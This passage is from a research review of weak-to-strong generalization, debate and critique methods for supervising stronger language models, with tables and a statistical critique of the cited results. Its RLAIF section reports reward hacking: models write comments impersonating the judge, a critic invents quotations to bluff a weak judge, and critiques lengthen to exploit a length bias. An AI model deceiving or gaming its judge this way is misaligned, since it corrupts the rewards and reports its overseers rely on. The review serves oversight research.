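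| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 1.5 / 3.4 = 44.1% | 2.6 / 3.4 = 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 2.0 / 3.9 = 51.3% | 2.7 / 3.9 = 69.2% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 0.7 / 2.3 = 30.4% | 1.3 / 2.3 = 56.5% |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 0.7 / 2.0 = 35.0% | 1.4 / 2.0 = 70.0% |

The debate ensemble raises accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. Lang and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their tables have no error bars. If their SciQ test set had 2,000 examples, like Sang's, an accuracy of 92% would have a standard error of about 0.6 points from sampling alone, and differences between training runs would add to that. The improvement is more convincing because it appears on all four datasets, but a few repeated runs would have been stronger evidence.

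The AnthropicHH result should not count as evidence. Every score lies between 48.8% and 50.8%, and guessing would get about 50% on a balanced two-way task. Even the ceiling model, which was trained on ground truth, had learned almost nothing, so there was no real gap to recover. The 70% PGR on human preference data would otherwise be very impressive, since Burns and colleagues usually recovered about 10% in reward modelling.

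Lang and colleagues also never report how accurate the debate-assisted supervisors were, so their results don't show how much of the student's improvement came from better labels. They calculate PGR from the accuracy of a 7B model trained without debates. On SciQ, that model scored 90.0% and the final student 92.6%. If debate raised the supervisor ensemble's accuracy to 92.6%, the student only matched its teachers, and the whole improvement came from better labels. If the ensemble stayed at 90.0%, debate did not make the labels more accurate, and the student generalized better from them for some other reason.

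Lang and colleagues used only plain finetuning to train students on debate labels, so their experiment can't show whether gains from debate and the confidence loss add up. They tested the confidence loss separately, on labels from the ordinary supervisor, where it changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points in either direction. They suggest that the gap between the 7B and 14B models may be too narrow for it to help much.

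### Is it the debate or the averaging?

Lang's own ablations (tests that remove or replace one part of a method) suggest that debate alone helped very little. A student trained on labels from a single debate-assisted model scored 91.7% on SciQ, 88.2% on BoolQ, 88.4% on CosmosQA and 49.5% on AnthropicHH, which is 0.2 points better than plain labels on three datasets and no better on the fourth. Using four models that read the same debates and differed only in their random seed for finetuning improved on one model by at most 0.2 points. Most of the gain appeared only when each of the four models had its own set of debates.

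Lang and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the arguments is what matters. That seems right, but the arguments may not have to come from a debate. Four debates contain four samples of what the strong model knows about a question, and averaging over several samples often helps on its own. In Sang and colleagues' experiments with background knowledge, combining 11 runs raised the supervisor's accuracy from 74.9% to 76.8% without any debate. The missing controls are an ensemble of four ordinary weak models and an ensemble whose members each read a different set of one-sided arguments.

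The comparison with other oversight methods doesn't fill this gap. Lang and colleagues replaced debate with consultancy, choosing the consultant's answer at random. They also tried market-making, Evan Hubinger's idea in which a single debater tries to change the weak model's mind. In their version, the strong model argued for whichever answer the ordinary supervisor had rejected.

| Source of the attached text | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
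|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain labels) | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Consultancy | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| Market-making | 91.6 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Debate, one weak model | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Debate, four weak models with different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |

Lang and colleagues compare a four-model debate ensemble with consultancy and market-making, but don't say whether those alternatives also used ensembles. If they didn't, the fair comparison is with a single debate-assisted model, which reduces debate's lead to between 0 and 0.6 points.

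Both alternatives were also easy to beat. They ran for one turn instead of three, so the weak model had less to read. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that a consultant with a random answer is a weak baseline. Market-making was at a greater disadvantage on SciQ, because the supervisor was right 90% of the time, which left the debater arguing for the wrong answer in about 90% of cases.

Students improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, then hardly changed with five or six. Gains from averaging usually shrink gradually, so the jump at four may just be noise.

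### Has anyone repeated the result?

There appears to be no published replication of Lang's debate result. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024), in *Explanation, Debate, Align*, propose a framework in which a judge compares explanations from a weak and a strong model. Their ablations remove the confidence loss, the intermediate models and the extra training on task text, but never debate, so they don't show whether debate contributes anything. Several of the paper's main figures, including the effect of the confidence loss on median PGR, match those Burns and colleagues had already published.

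Lang, Huang and Li's follow-up, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), was a good opportunity to repeat the debate experiment with a wider gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. It uses the same 14B student and three of the same datasets, with a 1.8B supervisor that trails the ceiling by about 10 points. However, it drops AnthropicHH and cites debate without including it among the baselines.

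The new method relies on the strong student's own knowledge instead of improving the supervisor. The researchers train a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

This method beat plain weak labels by about 2.5 points of accuracy on each dataset, which improved PGR by 23 to 26 percentage points. Debate improved PGR on the same three datasets by 18 to 32 percentage points with less than half the gain in accuracy, because the gap between weak and strong performance was much narrower in its experiments. The two methods look about equally good in PGR, but the selective method's gain is far less likely to be noise than debate's.

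This approach also has a weakness, because its classifier needs ground truth to train on. The researchers trained it on ARC, another set of science questions. It transferred well to SciQ but not to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. There it scored 47.7 on a measure for which guessing scores 50, so it was no better than chance at predicting which problems the model could solve.

The follow-up also gives a reason to try debate together with the confidence loss. On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student worse when GPT-2 supplied labels that were about 65% accurate (62.2%, against 65.9% for plain finetuning). It helped when the 1.8B Qwen model supplied labels that were about 79% accurate (82.5%, against 80.9%). Perhaps a student can rely on its own guesses only after learning from reasonably good labels, in which case better labels would make the confidence loss more useful. On SciQ,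 though, the confidence loss helped with both supervisors, so this is only a hypothesis worth testing.

### Do more accurate labels make better students?

The case for debate-assisted labels assumes that improving the labels improves the student, which is often true. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds, in both theory and experiments, that choosing a stronger supervisor can improve the student. Sang's results mostly agree, but the student usually improves much less than the supervisor and sometimes doesn't improve at all.

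Besides testing oversight methods, Sang and colleagues built ensembles of GPT-2 models in several ways. A bootstrap ensemble combines models trained on different random samples of the data. A layer ensemble combines predictions read from different layers of one model. Boosting trains models in sequence, each focused on examples the earlier ones got wrong. All the tests below used SciQ.

| Change to the supervisor | Supervisor accuracy (%) | Student | Student accuracy (%) |
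|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 67.6 → 74.9 | Qwen 7B | 82.6 → 84.8 |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 67.6 → 76.8 | Qwen 7B | 82.6 → 85.1 |
| Debate, one round | 67.6 → 64.2 | Qwen 7B | 82.6 → 81.9 |
| Debate, three rounds | 67.6 → 66.7 | Qwen 7B | 82.6 → 82.2 |
| GPT-2 small, bootstrap ensemble | 66.1 → 68.9 | GPT-2 XL | 68.2 → 68.2 |
| GPT-2 medium, bootstrap ensemble | 69.4 → 71.4 | GPT-2 XL | 73.0 → 73.8 |
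| GPT-2 medium, layer ensemble | 69.4 → 71.9 | GPT-2 XL | 73.0 → 73.1 |
| GPT-2 small, AdaBoost | 68.5 → 68.6 | GPT-2 XL | 68.5 → 67.6 |
| GPT-2 small, gradient boosting | 68.5 → 69.5 | GPT-2 XL | 68.5 → 67.9 |

Background knowledge improved the supervisor by 7.3 points and the student by 2.2. When Sang and colleagues put the labelled examples in the student's prompt instead of finetuning on them, the same improvement in the labels improved the student by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. The layer ensemble was more accurate than the bootstrap ensemble but produced a slightly worse student. Gradient boosting improved the supervisor by a point but made the largest student worse. They think boosting gained its accuracy on a few difficult examples that were unlike the rest of the data, so the student learned nothing useful from them.

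Many of these differences are under one point, and the order of any two rows could easily change in a repeat run. The general pattern is more reliable. A simple explanation for the pattern is that correcting a mistake a strong student would have ignored anyway makes the labels more accurate without improving the student.

The source of the supervisor's help may also matter. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would predict. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students that were less similar to their supervisors gained more from weak labels.

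In both debate experiments, the strong model that helped the supervisor was the same pretrained model as the student. Its arguments can therefore correct labels only with knowledge that the student already has in some form. They may also make the supervisor's remaining mistakes more like the student's own. This could explain why Sang's much better labels improved the student only modestly, although neither team measured how similar the supervisor's and student's mistakes were. An easy way to test this would be to run the debate between models from a different family than the student's.

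### Which mistakes does the student inherit?

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of why the more accurate supervisor can be the worse teacher. In the simplest version, the student can represent only certain patterns, and training finds the closest match to the labels among them. Let e be the supervisor's error. It splits into a part the student can represent, Pe, and a part it can't, Qe. With average squared errors:

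supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student reproduces all of Pe and none of Qe, so it has lower error than its supervisor only when ‖Qe‖² is larger than A.

Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if A is 2 and the student can represent 1 of the 5 units of the supervisor's error in the first case and 4 in the second. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 in the first case and 2 + 4 = 6 in the second.

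Suppose debate removes 3 of the 4 units that the student in the first case can't represent. The supervisor's error falls from 5 to 2, but the student's error stays at 3. If debate had instead removed the one unit that the student can represent, the supervisor's error would have fallen only from 5 to 4, but the student's would have fallen from 3 to 2.

Debate probably changes which errors the supervisor makes, as well as how many. Sang's student received the question, the proposed answer and the label, but not the arguments. If a supervisor sides with the wrong debater because of persuasive wording, the student's data doesn't include the cause, so the mistake looks random. But some false answers may reliably attract persuasive arguments, as "hydrogen" might, and a student built from the same model as the debaters could learn that pattern. After one round of debate, Sang's supervisor had lost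 3.4 points and the student only 0.7, which is consistent with many of the new mistakes being hard to copy, though the numbers are too noisy to support a stronger conclusion.

Developers can't work out which mistakes the student will inherit just from how the supervisors agree and disagree. Li and Cai construct two situations that differ only in the hidden truth, with every supervisor and student making the same predictions in both. A student trained on one supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other, so developers need some trusted labels to tell the situations apart. The number needed to choose good weights for a group of supervisors depends on the noise in the labels and on how many distinct choices there are, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. It doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation. A developer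 deciding between plain and debate-assisted labels might therefore need relatively few trusted answers, and should use them to compare the two students as well as the two sets of labels.

These results apply to squared error and to students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, so they don't cover finetuning all the weights of a language model. The experiments are entirely synthetic. In one of them, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors had structure and 0.70 when they didn't. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is a poor guide to value in practice.

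Other recent methods try to pick out the useful labels or avoid labels altogether. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small labelled set to train a predictor of whether a weak label is correct, based on the supervisor's internal activations. The student trains only on labels that the predictor rates as reliable. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) argues that filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the student weaker on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the questions and the labels, and reaches a PGR of up to 100% with some models on maths problems. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model only comments on the strong model's answers, and the strong model learns to answer as it would after reading those comments.

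## Can debate or critiques help a weak judge reward a stronger model?

Weak labels stay the same while a student trains on them, but in reinforcement learning the judge keeps scoring new answers as training changes the model. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 5% of a model's answers at the start. If a student trains on those verdicts as fixed labels, wrong approvals stay at 5% of its training data. But a model trained against the judge can reward hack, learning to write the kind of answer the judge wrongly approves until such answers make up much of its output.

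A judge therefore has to stay accurate on answers from a model trained to win its approval. Most debate experiments test the easier question of whether debate helps a judge evaluate answers the model gives without that training.

### Judges who cannot see the evidence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story. A tool marked every quotation that appeared in the story, and the judge was told to trust only those.

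| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge with access to the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed most of the gap.

For the human tests, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They avoided selecting on accuracy because real overseers would have no correct answers to check against. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. The judges also gave a confidence with each verdict, and they tended to be underconfident in debates. Among people who only read the finished debate, dropping every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. This is encouraging for Radhakrishnan's proposal to train a reward model only on confident comparisons,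 though his raters would often have no verified quotations to rely on.

The same experiments include a mild test of optimization. The researchers had each debater write up to 16 drafts and used another model to pick the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. But the researchers didn't update the debaters' weights, and picking the best of 16 drafts puts far less pressure on a judge than a long training run does.

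Hiding the story from the judge also makes the task unusually favourable to debate, because part of a debater's job is to give the judge the right quotation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may instead differ from their judges in reasoning ability, which a quotation tool cannot provide.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks. In six of them, which covered maths, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

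Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is a harder baseline. Debate beat it on the three reading tasks where the judge could not see the article, though giving the judge the article worked better still. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because language models get plenty of practice answering questions but very little judging debates. Lang and colleagues got better results after finetuning their judges on debates, which fits this explanation.

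In a variation on consultancy that is more relevant to training, the consultant could choose which answer to defend, and judges found it equally convincing whether it chose correctly or wrongly. Such a judge can look accurate and still be useless as a source of reward. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions and the judge accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. The judge's verdicts are correct 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), but right and wrong answers earn the same average reward, so training on that reward doesn't favour the right ones. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less likely to accept a correct choice and much less likely to accept a wrong one.

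### When does a critic improve the reward?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when debate helps a weak judge. A strong model proposes an answer to a problem, and a second copy of the model acts as a critic, stating whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and both sides' arguments, then decides whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy condition, the strong model defends its own answer and there is no critic. Neither model has to argue for something it considers false, so this consultancy is a fairer baseline than the usual one.

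They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for favouring one verdict. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If a judge approves all of 100 answers and 80 are correct, its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 is 160/180, or 0.89, for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

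| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) | Judge checks the claims: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
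| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the larger Qwen pair but not the gpt-oss pair, even though the models in each pair are about nine points apart on the same problems. The gap in problem-solving ability therefore doesn't explain which pairings benefited.

In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. The judges in the successful pairings also checked the critic's claims, for example by running a proposed counterexample through the code. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critic, and just summarized each side's arguments. The last column of the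 table comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a better critic and a judge that checks. But the same two pairings lacked both, so we can't tell from the data whether one would be enough. The successful pairings also contain the most capable models, and with five pairings many other explanations would fit. The researchers treat their rule as a hypothesis. They suggest that developers measure the critic's lead over the judge before using debate to assign rewards. This is sensible, but it requires some problems with known answers.

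The size of the gain depends on the judge and its instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the answer. The 35B Qwen judge sometimes responded by inventing faulty counterexamples to correct programs. A simpler prompt improved its verdicts under consultancy and cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3, which is probably the better estimate. Replacing the judge with the 122B model had a larger effect. Under the original prompt, this raised macro-F1 from 69.2 to 80.5 points with consultancy, but only from 83.3 to 83.7 with debate. The critic made up for the smaller judge's lack of ability, so the more able judge needed it less.

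In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's output scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. Developers still need the judge, even though using the critic's verdict as the reward might be simpler, because the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the answer and they can't rely on that model to assess its own work.

Debate lowered judges' approval rate for wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left their rejection rate for correct answers about the same. The drop in wrong approvals was the most useful change for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

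Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases, and rebuttals made no measurable difference to macro-F1. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic brought no detectable gain with the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair's judge 5.6 points worse.

Debate can also appear to fail when the answer key is wrong. In the team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of the answers that failed the tests after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and unclear instructions. In one task, the instructions specified a range that included both the first and last day, but the tests required one day fewer, so two correct programs failed. A mostly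 automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

No model trained on any of these verdicts. The results show that a critic can improve the rewards for a model's current answers, but a model trained on those rewards would change both its answers and its critiques.

### What happens when the model trains against the judge?

A Google DeepMind team, again including Kenton, ran this training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

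1. The model writes a solution.
2. The same model, now acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.
4. Training updates the model in both roles.

The comparison run had no critic. The team used the correct answers only for measurement, except in another run that rewarded correct answers directly and served as a ceiling.

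They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the correct and incorrect answers the judge approves, and TN and FN count the incorrect and correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. The team treats a falling MCC as reward hacking.

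Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell and the model's true accuracy peaked and then declined. The model had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's evaluations also became superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

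Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it, against a ceiling of 77.3%. The team reports this as a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 45% (2.1 points out of 4.7). That figure isn't comparable with PGRs from weak-to-strong experiments, because it measures the gap from the model trained without a critic rather than from the weak judge. Using the judge's own 66.7% as the weak score, as Burns and colleagues would, gives a peak PGR of about 56% without the critic and 76% with it. Plain training against a weak judge was therefore quite effective until the hacking began. The critic helped mainly by keeping accuracy from collapsing afterwards, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

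Some of that stability may come from slower training, which would delay hacking even if the critic did nothing. For the debate runs, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower training. The team also pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and acknowledges that its statistics overstate how certain the higher peak is.

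### Do more turns help a weaker judge?

To make the judge weaker, the team switched off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. They then compared three arrangements: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and the solver's rebuttal.

Each added turn kept the judge's MCC more stable and the model's accuracy higher. With the rebuttal, the model trained against the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained against the normal judge with a critique. In early tests with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found.

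The transcripts suggest why the rebuttal mattered. The critic learned to bluff the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters, and the judge usually believed it. When the solver could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The judge improved even though the debate was poor, with the solver's replies becoming as shouty and accusatory as the critiques.

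The normal judge was also vulnerable, because it favoured length. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The team expects debate training to end in a hacked judge unless developers restrict the debaters in some such way. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions honestly made no difference. It was rewarded for winning, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

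These findings raise a problem for the method Elasky and colleagues suggest, in which an independent critic checks each answer only once. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic. A critic that can assess the solver's current answers may miss tricks the solver learns later.

The team also tried training the critic with correct answers while the solver stayed fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The model could already recognize many errors that it couldn't convince the judge of, so better critics alone may not raise accuracy much further.

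Wells and colleagues (2026) had less success. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a 30B Qwen model in a similar way on easier maths problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. The DeepMind team points out that the Qwen model could already do most of the problems, and that Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. That may explain the different results, but the main evidence that debate reduces reward hacking still comes from one team's experiment.

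### Training on weak critiques

The weak model could also be the critic, with no say over whether an answer is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues argue that pointing out a possible problem is easier than solving the task or judging a complete answer. Their algorithm, on-policy critique distillation, repeats these steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
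2. The weak model writes a critique of each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer after reading its critique.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
5. The strong model trains to behave, without the critique, as it does with the critique in front of it.

Suppose an instruction asks for a reply without commas, and the strong model is about to write one. Without a critique, it gives the comma a probability of 60%. With the weak model's advice to "check the punctuation rule" in its prompt, that falls to 10%. Training moves the 60% towards 10%, and does the same for every other token in the original answer. The loss adds up the differences:

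L = Σₜ KL( p(next token | question, answer so far) ‖ p(next token | question, critique, answer so far) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The version given the critique is the teacher and stays fixed during each update.

One experiment trained a 14B Phi-4 model with a 3.8B Phi-4 critic and tested it on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Another used a 4B Qwen model with a 1.7B critic on GPQA, which contains very hard science questions. The scores below are the average over eight answers to each question and the share of questions for which at least one of the eight was right.

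| Test and measure | Before training | Best score during training | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| IFEval, at least one of eight | 76.0% | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| GPQA, average | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| GPQA, at least one of eight | 70.3% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Jin and colleagues highlight the best scores, but finding the best checkpoint requires an answer key. The IFEval average holds up through the last checkpoint. On GPQA, the average at the last checkpoint is only about one point above its starting value, a difference that could easily be noise with 121 test questions.

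The filter is a bigger problem for using the method for oversight, because applying it requires knowing whether each revised answer is correct. Developers who knew this could reward correct answers directly. Otherwise, they would need a judge to run the filter, and the strong model could learn to produce revisions that the judge wrongly accepts.

It is also unclear how much the critiques' content matters. The researchers first tested critiques on strong models without any training. On IFEval, at least one of the strong model's 16 attempts at each question was right 77.8% of the time without critiques and 90.8% with them. The researchers then reused a single critique for all 16 attempts, choosing one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one wherever such a critique existed. The score was still 88.0%, so most of the improvement may come from giving the model a second try. They did not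 test having the strong model revise its answer without a critique, which would have settled this. Content seems to matter more on the hardest GPQA questions, where harmful critiques chosen in the same way removed the whole gain.

### Would a weakly supervised reward model withstand optimization?

Many of Leike's designs in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* depend on the answer to this question, which he left open.

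None of these experiments tests this directly. Burns and colleagues never optimized anything against their reward models. The DeepMind team applied a lot of optimization, but used a weak model as the judge without further training.

The DeepMind results suggest that a reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how accurate it will stay when a model is trained against it. The weakened judge with a critique and rebuttal started with a lower MCC than the normal judge with a critique, but its MCC declined at a similar rate, and the models trained against the two judges were almost equally accurate in the end. The team thinks the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. PGR measures only performance on a fixed test set, so a reward model with a high PGR could still lose accuracy quickly during training.

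A strong reward model should be harder to fool with crude tricks such as impersonating the judge, because it can follow the mathematics. But it may still inherit the weak judge's biases, and one bias could be enough to allow hacking. When the DeepMind team trained on a fifth of the problems, hacking set in faster. The team concluded that ways of fooling a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A model that finds a weakness on a few problems can then exploit it on all of them.

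Small changes to the DeepMind setup would be enough to answer Leike's question. Researchers could train a strong reward model on the weak judge's verdicts, freeze it, and train a solver and critic against it while tracking true accuracy. If the reward model's MCC fell more slowly than the weak judge's, weak-to-strong training would have made the reward more robust. If its MCC started higher but fell just as fast, the extra accuracy would only have delayed the hacking.

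## Can task decomposition or a chain of models extend weak supervision?

In the debate and critique experiments, a weak judge had to assess a whole answer at once. Task decomposition instead gives the weak supervisor smaller questions, which it is more likely to answer correctly. A chain of models keeps the question whole, but each model supervises one that is only a little more capable. Both methods replace one large step with several small ones, so a mistake at one step can spread to later ones.

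### How amplification trains a model

Christiano and colleagues illustrate amplification with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A person asks their assistants (copies of the model being trained) which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. The question about cost can be split again, into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person then weighs the answers, which requires value judgements as well as facts.

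It would be slow for a person to do this for every training question, so four processes run at the same time:

1. The person answers a sample of questions with the model's help, and the researchers record every subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's choices, including which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies.
3. This imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions, still with the main model's help.
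4. The main model trains to give the same final answers directly, without splitting the question.

As this cycle repeats, each round needs only one level of splitting, because the main model has already learned to answer the smaller questions. The finished model may also reach its answers in a completely different way from the person.

Splitting a task among several assistants can be useful even when it is inefficient. If ten assistants working together do only 10% better than one, their combined answers are still worth learning from.

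### How errors build up

Suppose a task has ten parts, the supervisor gets each part right 95% of the time, and one wrong part spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting everything right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The independence assumption matters a lot. Overall accuracy could be as high as 95% if all ten parts tend to go wrong on the same tasks, but it falls to 50% if no two parts ever go wrong on the same task. In many real tasks, the final answer can also be right even when one part is wrong. For example, a poor estimate of maintenance costs may not change which transit design is better.

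Errors can also multiply across levels of splitting. In the shuffle puzzle from the original amplification experiments, finding where an item ends up after 63 shuffles takes two questions about 31 shuffles and one simple lookup. Each 31-shuffle question splits into two about 15 shuffles, each of those into two about 7, and each of those into two about 3. If the model gets 99% of the three-shuffle questions right, and training reproduces every error without adding any, its accuracy would be about 98% for 7 shuffles, 96% for 15, 92% for 31 and 85% for 63.

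In their experiment, Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with each extra level. The model was also always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating, so this was not weak-to-strong generalization. The model started out answering at random, so it had no pretrained knowledge it could use to correct its supervisor.

Checks can catch some errors before the model trains on them. In a shortest-path puzzle on a network, the program checked that the proposed next point was connected to the starting point and returned a question mark if it wasn't. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the person and their assistants also inspect the model itself whenever it changes.

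Splitting a task further can make the result worse. *Hierarchical Debate-Based Large Language Model (LLM) for Complex Task Planning* (2025) combined decomposition with debate on 110 open-ended questions about managing 6G networks. The score was 81.2% after one round of splitting and debating, 72.8% after two and 68.5% after three. By then the system was producing 20 to 30 subtasks per question, many of them redundant or of little value. The experiment didn't train a student on the answers, so it doesn't show whether one would have ignored the poor ones.

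### How much would the student have to correct?

One could apply weak-to-strong training to the smallest parts of the task, as in Leike's decomposition design. The supervisor labels these parts, and a strong student trained on the labels learns to do them more accurately than the supervisor. The table continues the ten-part example and assumes the student would get every part right if trained on correct labels.

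| PGR on the parts | Accuracy on each part | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 90% |

A PGR of 0.1 is typical of the reward modelling results from Burns and colleagues. Their best language results are close to 0.5 without the confidence loss and 0.8 with it. Those PGRs come from other tasks, so the table only shows how much a given amount of correction would help. A lower ceiling would limit the benefit. If the student could reach only 98% on each part even with correct labels, it would have at most an 82% chance of getting all ten right.

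Developers could also reduce errors without training a student. If the supervisor attempts each part three times and takes the majority answer, accuracy on each part rises to 99.3% and the chance of getting all ten right to 93%. But this calculation assumes that errors in the three attempts are independent, and repeated attempts by one model often share the same mistake. Weak-to-strong training would be most useful for these shared mistakes, since voting can't remove them, but they are also regular, which makes them the easiest errors for a student to learn to copy.

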